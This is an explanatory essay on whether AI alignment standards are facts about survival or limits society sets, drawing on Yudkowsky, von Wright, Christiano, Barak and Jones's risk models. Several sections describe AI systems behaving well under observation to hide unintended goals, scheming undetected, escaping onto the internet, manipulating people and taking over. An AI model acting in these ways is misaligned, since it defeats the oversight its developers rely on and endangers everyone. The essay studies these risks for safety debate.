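# Is an AI alignment standard a fact about survival or a rule society sets?

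## What alignment standards are and why people argue over them

An AI alignment standard is a stated condition that an advanced AI system must meet, concerning its goals, its behaviour or the evidence for its safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Researchers, campaigners and companies have proposed many alignment standards and disagree about how strict they should be. Part of the disagreement comes from confusion about what kind of statement a standard is.

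Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, put that confusion into a fictional conversation in 2017. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company building "merchant drones", which fly around buying and selling goods in countries with poor markets. The company's head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once a prototype works. Amber asks Coral, a computer security professional, for a few tips to pass on to him. Coral replies that tips won't help. She says the project needs someone with a rare talent for security as a founder or fully trusted cofounder, not as an adviser appointed by investors. She also says it will take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

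Amber interrupts to call this an "unreasonably difficult requirement" and asks, "Can't you back down on it a little?" Coral finishes her sentence about that adviser, saying that the person in charge will probably "try to bargain down reality" by arguing with the adviser, who stands in for reality and loses. She is talking about Mr. Topaz, but the remark also applies to Amber.

Amber thinks Coral has set a rule and could relax it. In the companion dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, she even bets that Coral would relent for twenty thousand dollars. But Coral is stating what she takes to be a fact about which drones thieves will be able to rob. If she agreed that two extra weeks were enough, the drones would be just as easy to rob as before. In the companion dialogue, she tells Amber, "I'm not advocating a policy to you," and describes what a secure system takes as "more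 of a law of nature than a negotiable demand".

None of this makes Coral right. People often make false factual claims, and her refusal to haggle isn't evidence that hers is true. But if she is wrong, Amber's plea doesn't show it, because that would take evidence about drones and thieves.

### Superintelligence and catastrophe

The drones are an allegory, and in the companion dialogue Yudkowsky steps out of character to apply the same thinking to AI. The system that worries him most is a superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the campaigning think tank Future of Life Institute, defines superintelligence as an AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

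A misaligned chatbot is only a nuisance if its developers notice the bad answers and retrain it. Misalignment could become a disaster if people could no longer spot the faults. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but still worries, as he explains in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). His first reason is that people can still read through what a model did and judge it, but once a system is smarter than they are, its work may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch. Developers would then lack reliable corrections to train it with.

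His other main reason concerns the training itself. Companies have strong commercial motives to train AI on long tasks, such as running a business. Money, influence and staying in operation help with nearly any long task, so this training rewards pursuing them. If it produces a system with a long-term goal that its developers never intended, the system can best preserve that goal by behaving well under observation. Good behaviour earns good scores, so further training has nothing to correct. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of this route proving catastrophic at 20–25%. In late 2025 he still ranked it as the most concerning, but noted that developers had not yet done much training of this kind.

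The harm is thought to be so large because a very powerful system that pushes extremely hard towards a slightly wrong goal would create a world that people would find almost worthless. In a 2025 book quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people who quote odds for it count only literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. The estimates it gathers range from 99.99% (the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (the AI researcher Yann LeCun). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives 10–20% and calls all such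 figures wild guesses. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Critics in the same article suspect the companies of talking up their products to raise their valuations.

Some sceptics expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. A writer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objected that the book's thesis depends on three questions it cannot settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. People who argue over alignment standards mostly disagree about how hard alignment is.

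### What the security mindset demands

Yudkowsky's standards are strict because he takes them from computer security. People with a security mindset trust a system only if there is a strong argument that it cannot fail, and they give little weight to a lack of observed failures.

Coral shows why with a calculation. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. A random input would hit one of these only about once in 10^2300 tries, so ordinary testing would find nothing wrong. An intelligent attacker who understands the program does not try inputs at random, and may well find one. The same can happen without malice when something searches through the possibilities and favours the odd ones, and a powerful AI does a great deal of searching. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* likewise argues for carrying the mindset over to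 AI because a system smarter than its designers may find ways of pursuing its objective that they did not foresee.

Her other example is a file of passwords. Amber would encrypt the file and hide the key somewhere else in the computer. Coral asks why she wouldn't hide seven keys, and Amber sees that this is silly, because a thief who can get at one hidden file can probably get at the rest. Security professionals instead have the computer store a one-way hash, a scrambled form that is enough to check a password but not to recover it. The case for the system's safety then no longer needs the assumption that a thief can't read the file.

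So designers are expected to explain in writing why the system is safe, relying on as few assumptions as possible. Finding and patching flaws is no substitute, because a designer could go on doing that forever, according to LessWrong's entry on the term. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that might improve itself overnight while nobody is watching. He says its developers should build it to suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it, rather than rely on an estimate of how fast it could improve.

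### "Probably impossible, and not necessary"

That phrase comes from Quintin Pope (2023), in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, rejected the goal of an approach so airtight that no level of malign intelligence could break it. His main argument is that alignment lacks an adversary. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers adapt, and soon it blocks almost none. If a training technique produces an AI with decent values 99% of the time, the training process doesn't adapt to defeat the technique, so the developers are close to a full solution. Pope adds that the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children. Torture or starvation could also make almost anyone act badly, yet nobody concludes that all humans are misaligned.

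Coral could accept the "impossible" half of his phrase without retracting anything, because a thing can be both required and out of reach. In that case the project fails, or sensible people don't start it. The "not necessary" half contradicts her, and it is the half that needs the argument about adversaries.

Pope grants that a bad enough failure would itself create an adversary, the misaligned AI. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, a reply to sceptics of the security mindset, goes further and argues that the conflict can arise without an attacker. If the designers' safety assumptions are false, the designers need the system to behave as though those assumptions were true, while training pushes it towards behaviour that fits the truth. Pope's case looks strongest where people can see what a model is doing and correct it, but Hubinger expects that condition to lapse.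 A technique that works 99% of the time is nearly a solution only if the world can tolerate failure in the other 1%.

Some critics argue that assurance is literally impossible. *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* appeals to the halting problem, the theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. According to a reply there, this rules out only a checker that gives a verdict on every program. A checker that may answer "uncertain, please improve it" is possible, and programmers can revise their code until it passes.

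### Three sample standards

In ordinary words, a standard might run like any of these:

- The AI's goals must be exactly right.
- Nobody may build a superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe.
- The chance that the system causes a catastrophe must be below one in a million.

The demand about goals comes from the worry that an AI could pursue slightly wrong goals very hard. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts the demand only for an AI that people would let reshape the future without ever correcting it, which he thinks no one should be building. He argues that an AI that follows instructions safely can have stranger and more flawed motives, as long as it rejects every real opportunity to go rogue. He compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough to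 use.

The demand about evidence is a shortened version of the statement that the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The one-in-a-million figure is invented for illustration. Aviation and nuclear power do use numerical limits on risk, but AI companies' published safety frameworks typically do not, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The frameworks tend to tie precautions to capabilities. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company tightens its security.

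All three say "must" or "may", and those words leave a good deal unclear, including whether a condition is necessary or sufficient. Suppose a lorry approaches a bridge with a gap of four metres. Being under four metres tall is necessary for getting through, since anything taller hits the beam, but it isn't sufficient, because a low lorry can still be too wide. Being an ordinary family car is sufficient for clearing the beam but not necessary, since plenty of vans clear it too. Coral treats the security mindset as necessary but not sufficient. She says that people with it sometimes fail to build secure systems, and that people without it always fail if the system is at all complex.

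The bridge also has a sign that reads 3.8 metres. The council chose that number and could repaint it tomorrow without changing the height of the beam.

An alignment standard can be read as a factual claim or as a policy. As a factual claim, it is a true or false statement about what must hold for people to avoid catastrophe if somebody builds the system. As a policy, it is a limit that people set and enforce, and can raise, lower or waive. What happens to the risk if people refuse the standard?

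### Two ways to refuse

"Refuse" also has two senses. A driver can disbelieve a clearance sign because he thinks the gap must be bigger than the posted figure, or he can drive on whether or not he believes it. Similarly, disbelieving a standard means thinking it is false as a claim about what survival requires, while setting it aside means building without meeting it, or repealing it, whatever one believes about its truth.

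Mr. Topaz does both at once, so the two are easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other. A company may think a safety rule is pointless and obey it because it is the law. A company may also believe the danger is real and carry on anyway. For example, in September 2026 VandeHei and Allen described AI developers going full speed ahead while practically begging for regulation or a global pause.

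Near the end of her talk with Coral, Amber tries a stranger kind of refusal. If Coral is right, Amber probably can't win, so perhaps she should assume that everything Coral says is false and plan for the worlds in which she has a chance. Coral calls this slipping into a "private hallucinatory universe". The new belief would change Amber's plans, and perhaps how she feels about them, but the drones would leave the factory with the same holes in them. Anyone who says that refusing a standard would raise or lower the risk therefore has to say whether they mean changing one's mind about the standard or building a machine that doesn't meet it.

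## The standard as a claim about what survival requires

On the factual reading, a person who states an alignment standard is making a claim of this form: if anyone builds a system of kind K and condition S does not hold, the probability of catastrophe is at least h. In symbols:

P(catastrophe | someone builds a K system and S fails) ≥ h

The left-hand side is the chance of catastrophe given that somebody builds a particular system in a particular state. K, S and h are unspecified, and two people who argue about whether AI "must be aligned" may not disagree at all if they have filled in these terms differently.

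### Filling in the blanks

The words "if anyone builds" make the claim conditional, so a world where nobody builds a K system avoids the danger of building one without S. The condition has to cover "anyone" because one careful company can't remove the danger by holding back while others build. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. On his account, even a joint halt by the biggest developers would only postpone the problem unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped worldwide.

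K sets which AI systems the claim covers. It can't cover all of them, because people have used AI systems with flawed goals for years without going extinct. Yudkowsky limits it to systems at a "dangerous" level of intelligence and gives examples. One is an AI that can break out on to the internet and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks. Another is an AI that can treat people as machinery to manipulate and has any two-way channel to them. Someone could argue that an unaligned system of either kind would fail to kill everyone, so the claim isn't true by definition, as it would be if "dangerous" just meant "would kill everyone if unaligned".

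The risk is at least h. Yudkowsky puts h close to 1, but someone else could agree with him about K and S and put it at 10%. The value of h also depends on what counts as catastrophe. A commenter on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, found the case for an AI takeover about 95% convincing if superintelligence comes soon, but put the chance of everyone dying after a takeover at only 10–30%. That commenter's h is very high if catastrophe includes the permanent loss of human control, but below 30% if it means only extinction.

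S can be necessary without being sufficient. The formula covers only the cases where S fails, so it leaves out other dangers. Even an AI with perfectly good goals might fall into the hands of a dictator, or a rival firm might build a worse one. The formula does give a lower limit on the risk of building a system that might not meet S. If h is 90% and the developers are 80% sure that their system meets S, the risk is at least 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, however well things go in the other cases.

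### A "must" that nobody issued

People usually use the word "must" to state claims about what survival requires, which makes the claims sound like orders. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright explained the difference between such claims and orders in "On Norms in General", the opening chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), which is based on his Gifford Lectures.

Von Wright starts with the word "law". Laws of nature describe regularities, and they are true or false. When a supposed law of nature doesn't match what happens in nature, scientists have to correct the law. Laws of the state tell people how to behave, and von Wright holds that they are neither true nor false. When people break these laws, the authorities normally try to correct the people, though sometimes they change the law. He groups laws of the state with military orders and traffic rules as prescriptions. A prescription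 comes from somebody in authority, who wants other people to act in a certain way, tells them so, and threatens to punish them if they don't.

Directions for getting something done are neither orders nor pure descriptions. Von Wright calls them technical norms, and his example is "If you want to make the hut habitable you ought to heat it." This isn't a pure description because it addresses someone who wants something, but it rests on the purely descriptive claim that the hut will not be habitable without heating. Von Wright calls a statement that one thing is a necessary condition of another "anankastic", from the Greek word for necessity. The statement about the hut is true or false whether or not anyone wants to live there.

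In the "Norms, Language and Truth" chapter of his Gifford Lectures, von Wright adds that the connection between heat and habitability would hold even if nobody had noticed it or put it into words, whereas a prescription doesn't exist until somebody issues it. He notes that "must" typically expresses natural necessity, while "ought" expresses both natural necessity and prescription. He was unsure whether a technical norm as a whole can be true or false, because it also involves what someone wants. So the factual reading of an alignment standard best matches the anankastic statement on which the technical norm rests. "If you want humanity to survive a superintelligence, you must achieve S" is the technical norm, and "If someone builds one without S, humanity will probably not survive" is the anankastic statement.

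If the standard states what survival requires, no one can relax it. The owner of the hut can waive a rule against lighting the stove after ten at night, but he can't make the night warmer. Coral was reporting a fact of this kind when Amber pleaded with her, and Yudkowsky takes himself to be doing the same about AI. He may be wrong about S, and he may change his mind about it, but neither would change how the AI behaves.

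A claim about what survival requires can be false even though nobody set it as a rule. Someone with a good enough sleeping bag might find the unheated hut habitable, in which case heating was never necessary, or was necessary only for people without sleeping bags. Claims about S can be wrong in the same way, because whoever makes them may not have thought of every other way of staying alive.

A sentence with an "if" can still be an order rather than a statement of fact. Von Wright's example is "If the dog barks, don't run." The order is probably based on the fact that dogs chase runners, but a parent could give it even if there were no such fact.

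### How much Yudkowsky and Soares ask for

Yudkowsky's stated bar for the outcome is far lower than the airtight alignment Pope objected to. In MIRI's list, he says he isn't asking for proof, exact human values, or certainty that an AI won't kill everyone. He would accept an AGI that carried out some enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. If there are any survivors, he says, you solved alignment. Soares uses the same standard to define a "safe" AGI. He doubts researchers will ever prove much about such systems and thinks pushing for proofs is unfruitful.

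Even odds is a strange place to draw the line, but Yudkowsky and Soares draw it there because they think the hard part is getting that far. Yudkowsky expects an AGI built on the present path to kill everyone with near certainty. He thinks almost all of the work lies in getting the risk below near certainty, and that whoever manages it could get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. Soares compares this to finding a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. Engineers can easily improve such a circuit by running it many times and taking the majority answer, but nobody can repeat an event that kills everyone. The comparison therefore has to rest on a guess that people who understood AI well enough to reach even odds would understand it well enough to do much better.

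Yudkowsky picked the 50% figure, and he would take those odds only because he expects far worse. That choice rests on the factual claim that h is close to 1.

He also requires the AI to be powerful enough to stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. A sponge is perfectly safe, he points out, but it can't do that. As a rough measure of the power needed, he uses the ability to destroy every GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on, though he says he doesn't advocate doing it. Soares expects that anyone who did deploy an AGI meeting the 50% line would probably have met it by keeping the AGI too weak to be of much use.

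Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question of perfection in the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they answer no to the question *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* They write that people who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error, but that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time in the near future would probably still bring catastrophe. Whether the risk falls gradually or all at once as alignment improves is a separate question. Their standard for an acceptable outcome is very low but their standard for the engineering is very high, and critics who notice only one of these tend to think they are either callous or impossible to please.

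There are two claims here. The first is that survival requires S, and the second is that nobody is on course to achieve S in time. Yudkowsky illustrates the second by imagining a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work. With that textbook, he thinks, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The textbook would make S far easier to achieve without changing what S is. The title of the 2025 book is true only if both claims are, and several of the book's critics accept the first.

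### Why they expect no second try

Yudkowsky's argument for a high h begins with how capable AI could become. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, passed everything humans had learned about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, and he sees no reason why AGI should stop at the human level. An AI far above that level wouldn't need an army. In his illustration, it sends orders by email and gets an unwitting person to mix the products, which gives it its own microscopic machinery. He also argues that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a smarter AI isn't automatically a kinder one. Almost any goal would also give an AI the motives that worry Hubinger, to gain resources and hide its intentions, and the resources it could use include the atoms people are made of.

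Engineers have made many lethal things safe, usually after a series of accidents. Yudkowsky says that practically all of the real lethality of AI comes from the lack of a second attempt. Developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that would kill everyone if they had got it wrong. With unlimited retries, he writes, people would work out in a hundred years which bright ideas were any good.

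In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why earlier tests can't stand in for the real one. The earlier tests happen while the AI can't yet kill everyone or resist correction, and the real one happens once it can. Suppose you're thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and could still beat him up and deny him the job. As the country's real dictator, he would face a very different kind of temptation, such as ordering the army to "oversee" the next election.

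A developer might try to fool an AI into thinking it could take over, and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only AIs dumb enough to be fooled. An AI that someone has told about a weapon is in a different position from one that has built the weapon and understands it in detail. Developers might instead learn to read the AI's mind and predict what it would do with real power. That could work if they had a good theory of how such minds change as they grow smarter, but they would have tested the theory only on weaker minds.

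The first premise in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* is that AGI capable of science and engineering will probably far outperform humans immediately or very quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares also believe in sudden jumps, but in the book's online material they call this a guess and say their argument doesn't depend on it. Even if an AI takes ten years to become capable of killing everyone, nobody will have tested it with that capability when it gets there.

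### "Right first time" and "nothing to learn"

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, published a long response to Yudkowsky's list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). His first objection is that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that we have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that we can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, he says, and can work on questions about the inner workings of AI that they can't yet answer. But nothing forces them to finish. When a bridge falls down, the project stops, but companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI without having solved alignment. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder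 for institutions but not so much harder for science.

In his passage on the first critical try, Yudkowsky grants that developers can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, but he gives reasons for thinking that this information won't help much. One reason concerns an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers, a problem he expects at the level of superintelligence. If, knowing nothing else, we suppose that this problem comes in the middle of the order in which alignment problems appear, then about half of them will first appear when the AI may already be hiding things.

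The middle is an arbitrary guess, as Christiano more or less admits, but he has a better answer. He argues that researchers can study deception early. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies, with or without the other problems. If they solve it, they can see the other problems and work on them. So the hidden half adds little to the danger that deception already posed. He also sees no foreseeable way of building AI that would require one big leap from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training a system as it gradually improves.

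Christiano's view is still compatible with the formula. He writes that if incredibly powerful unaligned AI systems were running on a server farm somewhere, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over its future. That is the factual claim, with K, S and a high h. He disagrees about how far away S is, and in 2022 he thought people mostly didn't know.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, goes further in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He doubts that there is a Before and an After. He says there would be many generations of Bob, who would start as an intern, then become a junior employee, then a manager of other Bobs, and later perhaps the actual mayor of a town. For the first real betrayal to come only when Bob runs the world, every earlier Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly, while doing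 nothing else perfectly. Barak expects to see failures of increasing size long before one could end the world. But he says people may have many chances to get AI safety right and still fail every time.

A reply in the same discussion argues that there is a gap between conditions where you can observe your failures and learn from them and conditions where "failure kills the observer". However smoothly AI moves from the first to the second, the lessons still have to carry over. Another participant agreed, but answered that lessons often do carry over. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. The existence of a gap does not by itself show that alignment is more like Bob than like the machine.

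The argument therefore depends on whether misaligned AIs would reveal themselves in time. One commenter describes a scenario in which they might not. Every scheming AI above a certain level of ability is clever enough to hide its scheming, and takeover becomes possible only at some higher level. Researchers could then study only the schemers below the first level, but their methods would have to work on every AI up to the second. A co-author of a study of scheming adds that companies have commercial reasons to train away whatever misbehaviour they notice without fixing its cause. The rate of observed misbehaviour would then fall to zero and look like progress. Barak, who worked on the same study, agrees that scheming is among the hardest things to investigate, but still expects to get useful insights from present and upcoming models.

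Barak's position has a real weakness because he expects to see failures of growing size, and that depends on the AIs being bad at hiding, the skill that matters. The opposite view also needs a coincidence. The AIs have to become good at hiding before they do anything that alarms people, and stay good at it in every copy that every company runs.

### Could a half-aligned AI finish the job?

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues most directly against the idea that people have to get S right themselves. The post calls a very strict version of S the "god emperor test". An AI passes if you could make it god emperor and it would still keep democratic institutions in power. By the post's account, most humans would fail, including a kind and seemingly ethical college friend who said he would replace all living people with a substance that experiences maximum pleasure.

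On this view, early AIs don't need to pass the test. Developers could start with an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert twelve months, where people can still check the work. They would ask it to build an AI that is trustworthy on twenty-four-month tasks, which would build the next, and so on. Each AI would have to align only a slightly more capable successor, and the gap would stay small because the AIs doing the checking improve along with the AIs they check. The final AIs might pass the test that the early ones would have failed.

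Commenters objected to the plan's starting point. One said that an AI you can trust with a year of research on aligning other AIs is already most of a solution, so the plan assumes what it was meant to deliver. Developers can check automatically whether a model cheated on a programming task, but it is much harder to check whether a proposed change will make the next model more obedient or better at escaping supervision. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book that a human-level AI couldn't solve the alignment problem, and that an AI able to solve it would be too smart to trust. The post's answer is that thousands of copies of a trustworthy one-year researcher could solve it together, and that these copies would have no obvious reason to suddenly want to take over.

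Alignment could also degrade over repeated handovers. If it has a 98% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving 35 is 0.98^35, or slightly less than half. This calculation assumes that damage is permanent, but the plan rests on the hope that an AI which follows instructions will build one that follows them better, repairing small faults. The calculation doesn't apply if faults shrink from one generation to the next, and 98% is too high if they grow. Tests in 2025 found that models sometimes acted covertly against instructions, and that countermeasures made this rarer without stopping it. Critics of the plan took this as a failure at the first step. The post's defence in the discussion was that rare scheming is much less dangerous, because models that rarely scheme tend to report each other.

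The plan weakens the factual claim less than its title suggests, because the AI at the end of the chain still has to be safe when it could take over. S is therefore still necessary for that AI. If the plan works, people can reach S through a long series of easy steps instead of all at once. The title of the 2025 book would then be false, and *AGI Ruin* would be far too pessimistic, but K, S and h could stay as they are.

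### What would show the claim false

The direct test is to build a K system without S and see whether anyone survives. A single survival would be strong evidence against a high estimate of the risk. If someone thought a 98% risk and a 10% risk were equally likely to be the correct estimate, then after surviving they should give the 98% estimate a probability of only about 2%, because it implied a 2% chance of survival and the other implied 90%. But they would have to be sure that the system really lacked S and that it wasn't just waiting to act. If the 98% estimate is right, the test would probably leave nobody alive to learn from it.

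The useful evidence is therefore about the premises. Barak complains that Yudkowsky and Soares have made such evidence impossible to provide, because they can dismiss any success with today's AI as evidence from Before. In the discussion of his post, he asked what would change their minds. One commenter who shares their worries wanted to see models with close to zero failures on safety tests, or a complete understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by 2025 standards. Either would make that commenter more hopeful but probably wouldn't change the overall verdict. Another warned against aiming for zero failures, since a company can achieve that by teaching its models to hide them. Barak said he would move towards Yudkowsky and Soares's view if AIs crossed some threshold and began to behave completely strategically, or if someone found a way to reach any level of intelligence without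 more computing power.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about evidence that begins before anyone has discovered Newton's physics. Aliens offer Earth great wealth for making a delivery to another star and threaten to destroy it if the delivery fails. Scientists then discover Newton's laws, which predict almost everything they observe, and want to launch. A regulator would have to refuse because Mercury's orbit differs very slightly from the prediction. The regulator would be right, since Newton's laws fail at the speeds the trip requires, but the scientists would be furious.

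The story is supposed to show that a long record of success proves little about new conditions. But Mercury's orbit could be measured all along. The warning came from Before, and anyone who took it seriously would have known not to launch. This is rather close to Christiano's point about experiments. The story also suggests what would count as real evidence against the claim. Researchers would need a theory that predicts how AIs behave when they gain new abilities and options, and they would have to keep testing it on models that weren't used to build it. If the theory kept passing, with no unexplained oddities, the case for expecting failure on the first critical try would get much weaker.

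## The standard as a limit that society sets

On the policy reading, a person who states an alignment standard is announcing or proposing a limit. A developer may build a system only if its conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe given that somebody builds it in its present state, is at most r. In symbols:

P(catastrophe | the developer builds this system in its present state) ≤ r

The formula resembles the one for the factual reading, but people estimate h, and can get it wrong, whereas they choose r, the tolerable risk. Yudkowsky's offer to settle for even odds, for example, sets r at 50%. Choosing one in a million may be reckless, or so timid that everyone comes to regret it, but like any of von Wright's prescriptions, the choice can't be false.

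Nobody can obey or enforce a bare number, so a working limit has other parts. The low bridge with the 3.8-metre sign has all of them:

- An author: the council, which has the power to put up signs.
- An addressee: drivers of tall vehicles. Cyclists can ignore the sign.
- A measure of risk: height in metres. The council cares about crashes, but height is much easier to check.
- A tolerable level: 3.8 metres, which leaves 20 centimetres below the beam.
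- A burden of proof: either an officer has to show that a lorry is too tall, or the driver has to show that it isn't.
- A procedure for change: the council votes, and somebody repaints the sign.

The invented standard of one in a million sets a level of risk but leaves open who would estimate it and whether the figure applies to each system or to each year. If it applies to each year, the risk adds up to about one in 10,000 over a century. The Future of Life Institute's statement gives no number. It uses the opinion of scientists and the public as its measure, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build.

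The burden of proof matters most when nobody can estimate the risk. In that case, developers can build if a regulator has to show that the risk is above the limit r, but not if the developers themselves have to show that it is below r.

### Measuring a risk and accepting it

In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), a book that came out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences, William Lowrance separated measuring risk from judging safety. By his definition, a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. Davis (1976) concluded from this in "Public safety", an editorial in *Physics Today*, that scientists and engineers can't determine whether anything is safe. They can measure or estimate the risk, but the public or its representatives have to decide whether to accept it.

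Lowrance's definition makes "safe" an awkward word in arguments about AI. Suppose a government accepts a 1% chance that a new system will kill everyone, the estimate is correct, and the system does kill everyone. By that definition, the system was safe. People who ask whether a superintelligence would be safe usually want to know whether it would kill them, and a government's decision to accept the risk doesn't answer that question.

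Measuring a risk and judging whether it is acceptable also overlap more than the definition suggests. Whoever measures a risk has to decide which harms to count and over what period, and those choices affect how acceptable the result looks. Measurements can also be missing. Davis gave the example of nuclear power in 1976, when nobody had complete comparisons of its risks and benefits with those of coal. Policymakers couldn't make an informed judgement about either, though newspapers were passing judgement in their headlines almost every day.

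### Where the numbers come from

Some industries have had decades to settle on a tolerable level of risk. A former risk assessor at ExxonMobil gives some examples in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. Well-run American oil and gas companies routinely accept a yearly risk of very roughly one in 10,000 that any single hazard kills someone. That is about the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts a one in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, but crewed launches have failed closer to 1% of the time.

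NASA accepts about forty times as much risk as a refinery does because astronauts know the danger and volunteer for it, and because NASA thinks the missions are worth it. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) objected for similar reasons to the idea that some risks are small enough to ignore whatever they are for. He argued that judging a risk requires considering the technology's benefits and the views of everyone who may be exposed to it, which for a superintelligence is everyone alive.

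People have set a limit on the risk of extinction at least once before. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. One of them, Arthur Compton, decided to leave the project if the chance was higher than three in a million, because he thought it would then be better to let the Nazis get the bomb first. Whether the atmosphere would catch fire depended on how nitrogen reacts in a very hot explosion, which the scientists had to work out and which Compton's choice of limit did not affect.

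The risk assessor compares Compton's limit with a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Even 5% is more than 10,000 times Compton's limit. The risk assessor admits that the comparison is rough, because the survey covers a whole field and leaves out the benefits.

### Jones's trade of growth against extinction

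An economist can try to calculate r instead of adopting the limit used for refineries. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Chad Jones of Stanford asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. He says that he can't give an exact answer and that his yearly risks are "completely made up". His models are useful because they show which assumptions determine the answer.

In the first model, each year of using advanced AI makes everyone 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes in a year. For each future year, a 1% chance of losing that year of life is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of consumption. People gain 10%, so continuing to use AI is worth the risk.

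As people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more relative to another year's spending. Once it is worth ten times their consumption, the cost has risen to 10% and they should stop. The general rule is to use the AI until

v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption c, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly chance of extinction.

How long people should keep using the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called gamma (γ). If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2, and an eighth when γ is 3. With γ at 1, people should keep using the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have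 accepted a 4% risk. With γ at 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2% risk.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, whichever of the three values is right. The loss in the first year is 2% of six, or 12%, which is more than the 10% gain. So when γ is 1, raising the guessed risk from 1% to 2% a year reduces the time they should use AI from 40 years to zero.

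In Jones's second model, people take a one-time risk when they adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. He calculates the highest risk worth taking for AI that brings 10% growth, and for AI that immediately brings infinite consumption. He repeats both calculations for AI that also doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
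|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, and people in rich countries are already fairly near it. In the lower rows, infinite consumption therefore adds little beyond what 10% growth provides. Longer lives add a great deal because, as Jones puts it, they come in the same units as the risk, so people are trading a chance of dying for a chance of living longer.

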